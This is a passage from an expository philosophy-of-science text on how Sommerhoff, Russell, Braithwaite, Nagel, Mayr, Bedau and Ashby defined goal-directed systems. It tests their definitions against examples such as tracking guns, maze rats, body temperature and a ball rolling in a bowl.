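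A gun that always lands its shell exactly 5 meters beyond the target passes the entropy test as well as a gun that always hits, because its outcome is constant. Low entropy shows that a system controls something, but we need a focal condition to judge whether the system is succeeding.

### The 1969 version

Stern quotes a later version of the definition from Sommerhoff's 1969 essay, *The Abstract Characteristics of Living Systems*. If an action is directed toward a goal *G*, then at some time *t*ₖ during the action

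*f*(*a*ₖ, *e*ₖ) = 0

must hold if *G* is to occur later. Here *a*ₖ is the value at that time of some variable describing the action, *e*ₖ is the value of a variable describing the environment, and *f* is a function that states how the two have to match. For the gun, *a* is the aim, *e* is the position the target is on course to reach, and *f*(*a*, *e*) is *a* − *e*. At speed 3, the tracking gun gives 30 − 30 = 0 and the fixed gun gives 20 − 30 = −10.

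In this version, the match is necessary for the goal but may not be sufficient, since a perfectly aimed shell can fail to explode. The 1969 essay also states that *a* and *e* must be orthogonal. This means that the basic laws of the system don't produce the match by themselves. A mechanism has to bring it about, and other combinations of *a* and *e* are conceivable starting states. For example, a gun could point at 10 while its target heads for 30. Orthogonality can't mean that *a* and *e* vary independently in practice, because the gun's aim follows the target.

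An example with two ice skaters shows why the orthogonality requirement is needed. The skaters weigh the same, stand still on smooth ice and push off from each other. A harder push sends both away faster in opposite directions, and the midpoint between them stays still. The strength of the push is a shared cause of both speeds, which always match, and mismatched speeds would move the midpoint. Without orthogonality, we would have to say that one skater's movement is directed at keeping the midpoint still. Orthogonality excludes this case because conservation of momentum guarantees that the speeds match. Nagel later adopted a similar condition.

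A seesaw is harder to classify. When one end goes down by half a meter, the other goes up by the same amount, and the middle stays at the same height. General laws of physics don't guarantee this match, because someone could saw the plank in two. It is guaranteed only if we take the rigid plank as given. But if we take the gun's wiring as given, its aim can't vary independently of the target's speed either. Orthogonality therefore depends on where we draw the line between the laws of a system and the mechanism inside it. Counting only general laws of nature makes the line clear, but it also makes the seesaw count as goal-directed.

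In his 1990 book, Sommerhoff connected directedness with improbability. He thought that living things amaze us largely because the results of their activity seem so unlikely, and that these results occur anyway because something directed brings them about. In the gun example, the tracking gun hits at all three speeds every time, while a gun that picked one of the three aims at random for each speed would have only a 1 in 27 chance of doing so.

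Stern is interested in the 1969 version because of this point about improbability. If *a* and *e* can take any value on a continuous scale, the exact match *f*(*a*, *e*) = 0 has a probability of zero under blind chance. Laws of physics also have this form. The law of refraction, for example, is an exact equation relating the angles at which light meets a surface and continues on the other side. Stern uses the comparison in a theory of how science can find strong statistical support for exact hypotheses that chance would almost never satisfy.

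The comparison is helpful for Stern's purpose but a poor guide to goal-directedness. He suggests that Sommerhoff's concepts can easily be adapted to physical systems. Yet if the law of refraction is one of the laws of the system, the two angles can't vary independently, so the light ray fails the orthogonality test, as the skaters do. An exact match can be extremely improbable under blind chance without being a goal.

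### Who chooses the outcome?

The definition doesn't specify which outcome to use as the focal condition. A gun that always lands its shell 5 meters beyond the target has no directive correlation if the focal condition is a hit, but it has as much as the tracking gun if the focal condition is a near miss of 5 meters. The correlation is the same whether the gun is badly adjusted or is well adjusted and firing warning shots.

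Sommerhoff can correctly answer that once someone names a focal condition, whether the correlation exists is an objective matter. This improves on the 1943 paper's "may be interpreted as directed". But it also means that a system usually has many directive correlations at once. The tracking gun's aim is correlated with the target's course with respect to hitting the target, denting its paint and making a loud noise next to it. Scheffler's objection about multiple goals therefore applies here too.

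The formal definition also doesn't settle which side is doing the directing, because its three requirements treat the response and the environmental condition alike. If we exchange the labels, the pheasant's course is directively correlated with the hunter's aim, with respect to the pheasant's being hit. The definition therefore allows us to describe the pheasant as directed toward the hunter's shot.

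The problem is worse in a case with no hunter. Two equal streams run down opposite sides of a valley into a pond, and a leaf floats in the middle. Heavier rain makes both streams push harder, but their pushes cancel, so the leaf stays where it is. Rainfall is a shared cause, the pushes match over a wide range, and unequal pushes would move the leaf. Orthogonality doesn't exclude the case, because the laws of physics allow one stream to run harder than the other. By the definition, one stream's push is directively correlated with the other's with respect to keeping the leaf in place, which hardly anyone would call a goal.

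Disturbing each side separately would help identify which system, if any, is directed. If someone slows the target, the gun changes its aim, but if someone knocks the barrel sideways, the target doesn't turn to meet the shell. If someone dams one stream, the other flows as before. By this test, the gun is directed and neither stream is. But the test adds a requirement to Sommerhoff's definition, which needs only *some* coenetic variable that produces a match, as rainfall does for the streams.

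### Goals that are never reached

The 1950 definition requires the actual response and the actual environment to bring about the focal condition. A gun with a bent barrel that misses at every speed is therefore not directed at hitting, even if it measures every speed correctly. The cat at an empty mousehole doesn't meet the definition either, because its crouching doesn't bring about a catch, even though there may be many possible cases in which a mouse comes out and the cat catches it.

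We could repair the definition by letting the actual case fall outside the range of success. Woodfield recommended the same change from actual to possible success, and it has the same problem with the cat and the alchemist.

The 1969 equation seems to allow for failure more easily, because it states only what must be true if the goal is to occur. When a gun misses, it can still be true that hitting the target requires *a* − *e* = 0, but this can also be true of a gun that someone fires at random. To tell the two apart, we need Sommerhoff's further requirement that a mechanism bring about the match, and in the gun with the bent barrel no mechanism does. We might say its mechanism is "supposed to" produce a match, but that is the kind of purposive term the definition was meant to replace.

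In his later books, *Logic of the Living Brain* (1974) and *Life, Brain and Consciousness* (1990), Sommerhoff turned to the brain, a natural place to look for the difference between a cat waiting for a mouse and a cat only resting beside a hole. But if the difference is that the first cat expects a mouse, then the expectation identifies its goal, and the match between the cat's behavior and its surroundings can only show how well the cat pursues that goal.

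## How did Braithwaite and Nagel define goal-directed systems?

The philosophers of science R. B. Braithwaite, at Cambridge, and Ernest Nagel, at Columbia, worked on definitions of goal-directedness at about the same time as Sommerhoff. Both wanted a definition that did not mention desires, expectations or vital forces, so that it could cover embryos and torpedoes as well as people. Biologists had already collected many of the facts that such a definition had to fit.

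### Russell's five marks

The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell called these facts the "directiveness" of living things and published a book about them in 1945. One chapter, which the Nature Institute reprinted in abridged form as Russell's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), lists five marks of goal-directed activity:

1. The activity stops when the organism reaches the goal.
2. If the organism doesn't reach the goal, the activity usually continues.
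3. The activity may vary. The organism may try another method when one fails, or use one method more when another falls short.
4. Organisms can reach the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings, so the end is more constant than the route.
5. Conditions limit the activity but don't determine it.

An experiment on rabbits illustrates the first mark. A rabbit that has lost a lot of blood makes new red cells until it has the normal number again, and a rabbit that receives extra blood destroys the surplus. But if an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and quickly replaces the blood, neither process occurs. So the rabbit's body is responding to a difference from the normal number of red cells, not simply to bleeding or transfusion.

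Persistence can be quite unintelligent. A flicker, a North American woodpecker, usually lays five to nine eggs. When someone took an egg from one flicker's nest every day and always left one behind, she laid 71 eggs in 73 days.

The single-celled animal *Stentor* shows both persistence and variation. It lives inside a tube, attached to a surface. If an experimenter directs a stream of fine particles at it, it bends away. If the particles keep coming, it briefly reverses the beating of its cilia, the tiny hairs that draw in water, and then contracts into its tube. After ten or fifteen minutes of repeated contractions, it tears itself loose and swims away to make a new tube. The order can vary, as *Stentor* sometimes reverses its cilia before it bends.

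Wounds show how one method can make up for another. A wound closes partly because the tissue underneath contracts and partly because new skin grows over it. According to the surgeon Alexis Carrel, whom Russell quotes, if something prevents one of these processes, the other speeds up, and the wound heals in the same time. Behavior can also make up for a failure of physiology. Rats that have lost their pituitary gland produce less body heat, and they build much larger nests.

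Some of the strangest cases fall under the fourth mark. If a newt loses the lens of its eye, a new one grows from the upper edge of the iris, which does not help form the lens in an embryo. Driesch's sea urchins had also reached a normal form from an abnormal beginning.

Russell didn't think coming to an end was distinctive of living things, because a stone also rolls downhill until it reaches the bottom. He also accepted that a physical system can reach the same equilibrium from different starting points. But he thought no stone could persist actively, use alternative means and succeed in spite of difficulties. He concluded that all living activity contains an element of striving, usually unconscious.

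Russell was not a vitalist like Driesch. *Russell, Edward Stuart* (2024), an encyclopedia article on his work, reports that as early as 1911 he held that organisms obey the laws of physics and chemistry, but that these laws can't fully account for how an organism acts as a whole. *Directive Behaviour* (1945), a review in The Spectator, says that the great majority of critical biologists had already considered his views and rejected them.

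We can accept Russell's observations without accepting his conclusion. The problem is his fifth mark, which he supported with an experiment on melon seedlings. The more of the seed's stored food the researchers cut away, the faster the seedlings grew for their size. Russell took this as evidence that conditions don't determine growth. But a growth rate that rises when the food supply falls still depends on the food supply. The experiment shows only that, contrary to what we might expect, less food doesn't always mean slower growth. Braithwaite and Nagel both assumed that physical conditions fully determine what a goal-directed system does, and tried to define the other marks on that basis.

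### Braithwaite's plasticity

Braithwaite presented his analysis in a 1947 paper and developed it in his book *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He saw no difficulty in explaining a deliberate action by the agent's intention. The cases that interested him were those without a conscious intention, such as a homing torpedo or, as he assumed, a rat in a maze. His definition has five steps:

1. Take a system in a particular initial state.
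2. Take everything outside the system that affects what happens in it from then on. Braithwaite called these factors the field conditions.
3. The initial state and the field conditions together determine a causal chain of events in the system. No later event helps to determine it.
4. Under some field conditions the chain ends at the goal, and under others it doesn't. The class of all the field conditions under which it does is the *variancy*.
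5. The system is plastic with respect to the goal if the variancy has more than one member.

If *e* is the initial state and *f* is a set of field conditions, we can write the fourth step as

variancy = every *f* for which the chain determined by *e* and *f* ends at the goal

A simple maze, which is not Braithwaite's example, shows how this works. Three doors lead to some food. A hungry rat tries the left door, then the middle one, then the right one, and goes through the first that opens. Each door may be open or shut, so there are eight possible arrangements. But if the left door is open, the rat never gets as far as the others, so it makes no difference whether they are open. That leaves four cases to consider:

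| Doors | What the rat does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left open | Goes left | Food |
| Left shut, middle open | Tries left, goes through the middle | Food |
| Only right open | Tries left and middle, goes right | Food |
| All shut | Tries all three | No food |

The variancy has three members, so the rat is plastic with respect to reaching the food. A second rat goes to the left door every time and waits there if it is shut. Its variancy has only one member, the case in which the left door is open, so this rat isn't plastic. When the left door is open, the two rats behave in the same way.

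To get this result, we have to ignore differences that don't affect the chain. Otherwise the second rat's variancy would have four members, because the left door can be open while the other two are in any of four arrangements. Almost anything would then be plastic, since some irrelevant detail could always have been different.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon explains the terms slightly differently in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, from his history of theories of explanation. For him, plasticity means that an agent has more than one way to reach its goal, and variancy means that it can succeed under many conditions. The two usually go together because different conditions usually require different ways of reaching the goal. The first rat, for example, succeeds in three situations because it has three routes.

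This analysis restates Russell's third and fourth marks in ordinary causal terms. The rat reaches the food by different means, but its initial state and the doors determine which means it uses each time. The end is more constant than the route only because several causal chains lead to it.

The variancy also includes conditions that don't occur. If the experimenter shuts all three doors, the first rat fails but still has a variancy of three. Braithwaite can therefore partly answer the objection that his theory covers only success, although the alchemist's variancy is still empty.

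Braithwaite's definition doesn't specify what produces the plasticity. Most philosophers who use the definition assume that some ordinary mechanism does. But Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, uses plasticity to define a stronger kind of goal-directedness that most philosophers who think everything is physical would say doesn't exist.

### Predicting the end without the route

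Braithwaite thought we could find out which conditions belong to a system's variancy in two ways. If we know how the system is built, as an engineer does with a torpedo, we can work them out from causal laws. We can also infer them from the conditions in which similar systems have reached the goal before, as we usually do with rats.

Braithwaite thought that explaining behavior by its goal is useful mainly when we have no causal explanation to give instead. According to Salmon, he regarded "the torpedo turned in order to hit the ship" as shorthand for a longer causal explanation that we could give, and so as philosophically unexciting. For a rat's behavior, we may have no such explanation. Braithwaite concluded only that nobody yet had a physical explanation, not that one was impossible.

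For Braithwaite, an explanation is an answer to a "why" question that gives "some intellectual satisfaction". That is a modest standard, but he also showed that knowing a system's goal can help us predict what it will achieve. Suppose a researcher has watched the first rat for weeks with different doors open, and it has reached the food whenever at least one was open. An assistant will now leave one of the three doors open, but the researcher doesn't know which. She can still predict that the rat will reach the food, because all three possibilities lie within the variancy. She can do this without knowing anything about the rat's brain, though she can't predict its route.

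To make an ordinary causal prediction of what the rat will do from its initial state, she would have to know which door is open and how the rat's nervous system responds to a shut one. With Braithwaite's method, she doesn't need to know either. In general, if every set of conditions that might occur belongs to the variancy, we can expect the system to reach the goal.

The method relies on two inferences from experience, and either can be wrong. The assistant might forget to open any door, or the variancy might be smaller than the researcher thinks. The second mistake is more likely when conditions are new. In Macfarlane's experiment, rats that had learned to swim through a maze also managed it by wading. A researcher who had only seen them swim would have had little basis for predicting this. She could guess that wading was similar enough to swimming, but what counts as similar depends on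 the mechanism behind the rats' behavior. A prediction from past success needs no knowledge of that mechanism, but it is safest when the new conditions resemble the old ones in ways that affect the mechanism.

### Nagel's formal analysis

Nagel published his analysis in 1953 and gave a fuller version in *The Structure of Science* (1961). Salmon notes that Nagel was less interested in torpedoes than in physiological systems that keep some condition steady. Nagel's main example was human body temperature.

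His analysis goes as follows:

1. Choose a system S and a state G that S can be in or out of. For the body, G is a temperature within the normal range.
2. Identify the variables on which being in G depends. Nagel called them A, B and C. In his illustration they describe the blood vessels near the skin, the thyroid gland and the adrenal glands.
3. Suppose that S is in G and A then changes so much that S would leave G if B and C stayed as they were. This is a *primary variation*.
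4. Suppose that B or C, or both, also change, and that S therefore stays in G or returns to it. This is an *adaptive variation*.
5. Check that the adaptive variation really compensates for the primary one. By itself, without the change in A, it would have taken S out of G.
6. Check that the same thing happens for a range of changes in A and not just for one.

If S passes these tests, it is "directively organized" with respect to G. The wider the range of changes in A that S can compensate for, the less A affects whether S is in G.

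A numerical example, which is not Nagel's, makes this easier to follow. Suppose a body loses 2, 4 or 6 units of heat an hour, depending on the weather. The heat it gains or loses overall is

net heat = heat production − heat loss

In the first body, production stays at 4 units whatever happens. In the second, production changes to match the loss.

| Heat loss | Fixed production | Net heat | Matched production | Net heat |
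|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose also that a net loss of 2 units lowers the body's temperature by 1 degree an hour, and that G is any temperature from 36 to 38 degrees. Both bodies start at 37 degrees with a heat loss of 4. When a cold wind raises the loss to 6, the first body cools to 36 degrees in an hour and then falls out of G. The second body stays at 37 degrees if it responds at once. If its response takes half an hour, it cools to 36.5 degrees and stays there, still within G.

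The change from 4 to 6 in heat loss is the primary variation, and the change from 4 to 6 in heat production is the adaptive one. The temperature stays steady because the two variables match. If production had risen to 6 on a mild day, when the loss was only 4, the body would also have left G, because it would have gained heat and developed a fever.

With a third variable, the body has more than one way to respond. Suppose B is the heat the body produces at rest and C is the heat it produces by shivering. At first B is 4 and C is 0. When heat loss rises to 6, the body can produce the 2 extra units by shivering. If it can't shiver enough, it may be able to raise B instead. This is like Carrel's wounds, in which one process speeds up when the other fails.

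Any of the variables can be the one that changes first. Salmon describes how an overheated jackrabbit in the desert cools itself by moving into the shade and widening the blood vessels in its large ears, which give off heat to the air. If the jackrabbit was hot from running, the primary variation was in heat production and the adaptive variation was in heat loss.

Nagel's analysis resembles Sommerhoff's directive correlation, since both require two things to match over a range of cases. But Nagel starts with a change in one variable and asks whether the others compensate for it. This helps with the example of the leaf floating between two streams. If damming one stream can count as a primary variation, the streams are not directively organized to keep the leaf in place, because the other stream doesn't compensate.

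### Why a pendulum isn't supposed to count

Nagel needed a further condition to exclude simple physical systems that return to equilibrium. If someone pushes a hanging pendulum to one side, gravity pulls it back, and it eventually comes to rest where it started. The displacement looks like a primary variation and the restoring force like an adaptive one.

He answered that the variables have to be independent. Sommerhoff had required something similar, and Nagel adopted his term for it, *orthogonality*, in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977), the first of two lectures on teleology that Nagel gave at Columbia that year.

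As in Sommerhoff's version, the variables may change together in practice, as long as the laws of nature alone would allow other combinations. With three possible values for each variable, the table of heat loss and production has nine possible combinations, and no law of physics rules out any of them. A patient under a general anesthetic may lose heat faster than she produces it, so that her temperature falls, because the drug weakens the responses that normally prevent this. So heat loss and production match in a healthy body because of how the body is organized.

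The pendulum is different. For a small displacement *x*, the force pulling it back is approximately

restoring force = −(weight / length of string) × *x*

If a 1-kilogram weight hangs from a 1-meter string, displacing it 10 centimeters produces a restoring force of about 1 newton, and displacing it 20 centimeters produces about 2 newtons. The weight, length and displacement together determine the force. A pendulum 20 centimeters to the right cannot have a restoring force of zero, whereas a body can lose 6 units of heat and produce only 4. No separate process in the pendulum responds to the displacement, so nothing in it counts as an adaptive variation.

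The philosopher Patrick Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, points out that Nagel defined independence in terms of *known* laws, so two variables that seem independent today might turn out to be connected by a law discovered later. Nagel accepted this, and in 1961 he had already wondered whether the line between goal-directed systems and others is fully objective. Critics have also questioned whether orthogonality separates pendulums from bodies.

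### Three views of goals

In the first of his 1977 lectures, Nagel compared three rival accounts of what makes a process goal-directed. On the *intentional view*, goals come from an agent's wants and beliefs. On the *program view*, a process is goal-directed because a program controls it. On the *system-property view*, which Nagel shared with Sommerhoff and the cyberneticists, a system is goal-directed because of how its parts work together.

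Nagel saw that the intentional view is attractive because it avoids backward causation. But it doesn't cover organisms too simple to have intentions, parts of organisms, or machines. Andrew Woodfield had tried to extend it by counting any process as goal-directed if it comes from an inner state sufficiently like a want. Nagel used the tadpole that turns into a frog as a counterexample.

Ernst Mayr proposed the program view. He used the word "teleonomic" for processes that have an endpoint and follow a program that evolved by natural selection. The program is mainly a set of instructions in the organism's DNA, and it exists before the process begins, so this view also avoids backward causation. Mayr distinguished closed programs, which are complete at birth, from open ones, which an animal can add to by learning. He accepted that feedback helps many processes reach their endpoints accurately,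 but he didn't think it made them goal-directed.

Nagel thought the distinction between open and closed programs was too obscure to apply in practice. He also argued that being controlled by a program isn't enough to make behavior goal-directed. The knee-jerk reflex follows an inherited program, but according to Suppes, Nagel thought it wasn't goal-directed because it lacked persistence. If someone holds the patient's leg down while a doctor taps the knee, the reflex doesn't adjust to produce the kick another way.

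Mayr also wanted to exclude "teleomatic" processes, his term for those that reach an end automatically by following physical laws. According to Okasha, Nagel replied that this would also exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include. The clock example would not have worked against Rosenblueth and colleagues, who had already decided that clocks have no purpose.

Nagel's main objection was that nobody can see the program. People judge from a salmon's behavior, not its DNA, that it is trying to reach its home stream. Nagel thought these judgments were usually right, so he looked for a definition based on what people can observe.

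Okasha thinks this objection confuses how we recognize a goal-directed process with what makes it one. This criticism seems right. People recognized gold by its color and weight long before they knew about atomic numbers, yet its atomic number is what makes it gold. Taylor made a similar point against Rosenblueth and Wiener when he distinguished evidence of purpose from purpose itself. Mayr could therefore agree that we discover goals by watching behavior and still hold that programs are what make behavior goal-directed.

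The knee-jerk example is a better argument because it concerns what makes a process goal-directed rather than how we identify one. Mayr could answer it by requiring the program to produce persistent behavior. But persistence would then distinguish the salmon from the knee-jerk, and it would be unclear why a program was still needed. A machine that formed by accident and behaved just like a homing torpedo would have no evolved program and no designer. Okasha and Tugby both describe theories like Nagel's as concerning how a system is organized, and Tugby adds that on such theories even an accidental machine could have a goal.

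Nagel's positive reason for the system-property view was that it applies in the same way to people, organisms without intentions, and machines. He illustrated it with the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 percent. The kidneys remove more water when someone drinks a lot and less when she sweats heavily. The variables are independent in Nagel's sense, because some diseases make the kidneys keep producing large amounts of urine even when the body is short of water.

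### Looking inside the system

Braithwaite and Nagel agree that a goal-directed system reaches or keeps the same state in varying circumstances, but their definitions require different information about the system. A researcher using Braithwaite's definition needs to know where a rat starts, which doors are open and whether it reaches the food, but not what happens inside the rat. Someone using Nagel's has to divide the system into variables and show that some of them compensate for changes in others. For a body that keeps a steady temperature, this means measuring variables such as heat production and the width of blood vessels as well as temperature.

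Nagel's definition requires less than the cyberneticists' definition of teleological behavior, which required negative feedback. In his analysis, heat production has to change when heat loss does, but it doesn't matter whether the body detects its own falling temperature or the cold air on its skin. A physiologist can establish that heat production matches heat loss before knowing which nerves connect them.

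This difference reflects the examples each of them had in mind. Researchers can change the doors in a maze more easily than they can explain what happens in a rat's brain, so an account that ignores the brain is useful. In physiology, they can often measure the relevant variables directly. According to Salmon, Nagel thought that many physiological processes already had full causal explanations. In those cases, Nagel's analysis, unlike Braithwaite's, identifies which changes threaten the goal state and which protect it. This is helpful when something goes wrong. If a patient's temperature falls, for example, a doctor wants to know whether the patient is losing too much heat or producing too little.

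But Nagel's analysis also requires more choices from the observer, who has to decide where the system ends and which variables to include. Putting on a coat is an adaptive variation if she counts clothes as part of the system, and a change in the surroundings if she doesn't. Braithwaite also has to separate the system from its field conditions, but he doesn't have to divide up the system itself.

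Braithwaite and Nagel also treated plasticity and persistence differently. Nagel regarded them as separate marks of goal-directedness. In Tugby's summary of theories like Nagel's, a system is plastic if it reaches an outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it adjusts to stay on course when something disturbs it. For example, a falcon is plastic because it can catch prey from many places in a field, and persistent because it turns when the prey turns.

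This meaning of "persistence" is narrower than Russell's. The flicker that laid 71 eggs persisted in Russell's sense because she didn't stop. She didn't return to a course after being pushed off it, and she did nothing to prevent the thefts. If her goal was a full nest, she was no closer to it after 71 eggs than after two.

Braithwaite does not define persistence separately, because his field conditions include everything outside the system that affects the chain from beginning to end. If the left door shuts as the rat reaches it and the rat goes through the middle one instead, "left door open at first, then shut" is another set of conditions under which the rat reaches the food. A disturbance along the way adds a member to the variancy, as does a door that was shut from the start.

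Braithwaite's version is simpler, but it hides a difference that Nagel's makes clear. The tracking gun is plastic, because it can hit targets at several speeds, but it can't correct a shot it has already fired. A tightrope walker, by contrast, can recover from many small disturbances while she is on the rope, but she can't get back onto it from the ground. Both have a variancy with several members, but the number of members doesn't show which can correct a mistake.

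The difference affects how we classify the snake's strike. By Braithwaite's definition, the strike is plastic because the snake can hit a frog in many positions. If Nagel's account requires both marks, a strike that the snake can't redirect isn't directed toward the goal of catching the frog, although the whole hunt may be.

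## Does a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl have a goal?

Nagel required independent variables because a definition based on plasticity and persistence alone would include too many systems. A ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and if pushed up the side, it rolls back. A pendulum comes to rest at its lowest point from either side, and a river blocked by a landslide fills the valley, spills over the top and continues to the sea. These systems reach one end from many starting points and recover from disturbances, but few people would say that any of them has a goal. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem.

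The psychologist Albert P. Weiss welcomed the comparison. In 1925 he asked readers to assume that every drop of rain eventually reaches the ocean. A drop may fall from leaf to leaf, sink into the soil, and pass through a brook and a river. Weiss said that we could call reaching the ocean the drop's purpose and each stage a means to it, and that human behavior is "merely a complication of the same factors." Hull (1937), in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, quotes this passage and explains that Weiss expected basic physics to account for both the raindrop and human behavior. Hull complained that Weiss had never shown how. To do so, Weiss would have had to state his assumptions about electrons and protons and derive the facts of purposive behavior from them.

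The comparison also leaves out the ability to get around obstacles. A drop that runs into a hollow stays there until it dries up, even if lower ground lies just beyond the edge, whereas a thirsty animal would climb out to reach water.

Nagel pointed out, in a passage that Suppes quotes, that before Newton people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they thought each was heading for its natural place.

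### Which tests does the ball pass?

If someone releases the ball three centimeters to either side of the lowest point, the slope pushes it toward that point. Farther out, the bowl is steeper and the push is stronger.

A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl looks like negative feedback, since the gap between its present and final positions produces a force that reduces the gap. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) would exclude the ball because its energy comes from whoever lifted or flicked it. But in 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped the requirement that an object supply its own energy, so they lost their reason for excluding the ball.

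The ball also meets Sommerhoff's 1950 definition of directive correlation. The coenetic variable is the ball's release point, the environmental condition is the ball's position a moment later, and the response is the push the bowl gives it there. Different release points lead to different positions and pushes, and each matching pair brings the ball to the bottom. If a ball on the left received the push the bowl gives on the right, it would climb toward the rim.

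| Test | Does the ball pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback, 1943 version | No | The ball doesn't supply its own energy |
| Negative feedback without the energy requirement | Yes | Being away from the bottom produces a push toward it |
| Plasticity and persistence | Yes | The ball reaches the bottom from anywhere in the bowl and returns after a flick |
| Directive correlation, 1950 version | Yes | Position and push match at every release point |
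| Directive correlation with orthogonality | Unclear | It depends on whether we take the bowl's shape as given |

Nagel refused to accept that the ball has a goal, because "goal-directed" would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. Bedau adds that if we accepted this, we would also have to attribute the wrong goal to a faulty system. For example, if a thermostat's sensor fails and the heater holds the room at 30 degrees, we would have to say that the thermostat is successfully pursuing a goal of 30 degrees.

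### Independent of what?

Bedau considers several versions of Nagel's independence condition. The simplest requires that at least two independent variables govern the system. This version excludes an ideal pendulum, but not one that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Most real pendulums would also meet it, because conditions such as air resistance vary independently of gravity.

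A stricter version requires two independent restoring forces. The system that regulates water in the blood has them, since the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has them too, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to the center. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude this pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the water in the blood and not to the other.

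Nagel's final version concerns the disturbance and the response to it, which he illustrates with Watt's governor. If someone unhitches the governor from the steam engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the governor's arms, so in a working engine the two match only because of how the parts are connected. Bedau replies that the same is true of the ball. If someone shatters the bowl, nothing pushes the ball back, so the match between the ball's displacement and the force that returns it also depends on how the system is put together.

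Whether the ball passes Nagel's test depends on which variables we choose. If we choose the ball's distance from the center and the force on it, and take the bowl's shape as given, the ball fails because the laws of physics determine the force from the distance. If we instead choose the ball's position and the slope of the surface there, the ball passes because a potter could make a surface with any slope at any place.

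Nagel could still distinguish the governor from the bowl, because the governor's arms move when the engine speeds up, whereas the bowl doesn't change when the ball moves. The ball only reaches a place with a different slope. This suggests that a goal-directed system needs a part that responds to the disturbance.

Making the causes more complicated doesn't provide such a part. Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The temperature around the rubber band depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum's motion has very indirect causes, but the pendulum seems no more goal-directed than an ordinary one.

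### Energy, signals and programs

Perry excluded the marble by requiring an organism to draw on its own reserve of energy. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) similarly distinguishes a cube resting on a table, which has a fixed quantity of energy, from a steam engine or thermostat, which has a plentiful supply.

Requiring a goal-directed system to have an energy supply excludes the ball but not a hurricane, which draws its energy from warm, moist air and restores itself after disturbances. Few people would say that a hurricane is trying to persist. The requirement also excludes the soaring hawk.

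We could also require a signal, a small change that controls a much larger flow of energy. In a thermostat, a slight bend in a metal strip switches on a powerful heater. But something similar happened about two billion years ago in uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon. Groundwater slowed neutrons enough to keep a nuclear chain reaction going. When the rock became too hot, the water boiled away and the reaction stopped until more water seeped in. Anyone who thinks a thermostat has a goal but the uranium did not needs to find another difference between them.

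Mayr would class the uranium as "teleomatic", like a falling rock or a piece of cooling iron, because it had no program. Suppes, in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*, shared Nagel's main objection to this view, that we identify goals without seeing any program. But that objection concerns only how we recognize goals. Nagel's example of the knee-jerk reflex is more convincing, because the reflex has a program but apparently no goal.

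It is also unclear what counts as a program. If any structure that determines an end counts, then the shape of the bowl is a program for getting the ball to the bottom. Mayr could require the program to consist of genetic instructions or computer code, but genes only partly explain how an embryo develops. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, argue that the genes inside a single cell contain no information about where that cell is in the embryo. The cell gets this information from chemical gradients that extend across many cells. In an early fruit-fly embryo, such gradients guide where the head and limbs will form. Mayr could reply that genes help produce the gradients, but he would then have to accept that much more than genes directs development.

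### A benefit or a history

Bedau thinks the ball lacks a beneficiary. He imagines an animal whose sense of balance comes from an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The marble moves as it would in an ordinary bowl, but its movement is good for the animal, and we would readily say that the organ has a function. The same is true when people use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable.

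On Bedau's account, something can be good for a thing only if that thing has interests of its own. Water is good for a plant because the plant can be better or worse off regardless of what anyone thinks. A vortex in a draining bath also needs a steady supply of water, but the water isn't good for the vortex because the vortex has no interests. By the same reasoning, nothing would be good for a hurricane.

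Bedau's example of the balance organ doesn't show that a benefit can create a goal. The marble gains a function because it helps an animal keep its balance, but the goal is the animal's, and most theories would say that the animal had goals anyway. Bedau answers that being part of a larger, more complex system isn't enough, because a solar system with many planets and moons can contain a simple equilibrium without having any goals. But his answer shows only that complexity isn't what matters, since a solar system doesn't find food or steer around obstacles as an animal does.

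A better test is the machine that forms by accident and behaves just like a homing torpedo. It follows a ship through every turn, but it benefits nobody. Bedau allows that a system can be goal-directed without actually benefiting anyone, if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would. Nobody believed or intended that about this machine, so he would have to say that it is no more goal-directed than the marble. His condition may well explain which systems have a stake in what they do, but it doesn't explain how this machine differs from the marble.

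The accidental torpedo is also a problem for theories that require a history. Wright held, roughly, that behavior is directed at an end only if it occurs because it tends to bring about that end. On a version that appeals to natural selection, a woodpecker hunts for grubs because doing so fed its ancestors, but past usefulness doesn't explain why the ball rolls downhill.

This is a convincing reason to exclude the ball, but selection can identify the wrong end. Wright's plankton, for example, seek steady light but probably gain safety from predators. Okasha points out that the example works only because steady light and safety are merely correlated. If steady light had been a step toward safety, selection would have favored both, and we could have called either one the function. As it is, the history of selection explains why the behavior is useful but not what it is directed at.

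### Accepting the ball

Ashby thought we could call a pendulum goal-seeking without any metaphysical implications. A medieval scientist would have said that it "seeks the centre". Ashby argued that when something displaces a stable system, its movement matches the displacement and returns it to equilibrium, so different disturbances produce different, appropriate reactions.

Ashby was more careful about where to locate the stability. A ball rolling from a ridge into a trough seems unstable if we think of the ridge and stable if we think of the trough, so he studied the surface instead of the ball. He described a system by its *field*, the pattern of paths that its variables would follow from different starting states. A region of the field is stable if no path that starts there ever leaves. So we can't say whether the ball has a goal until we have chosen the variables and the region.

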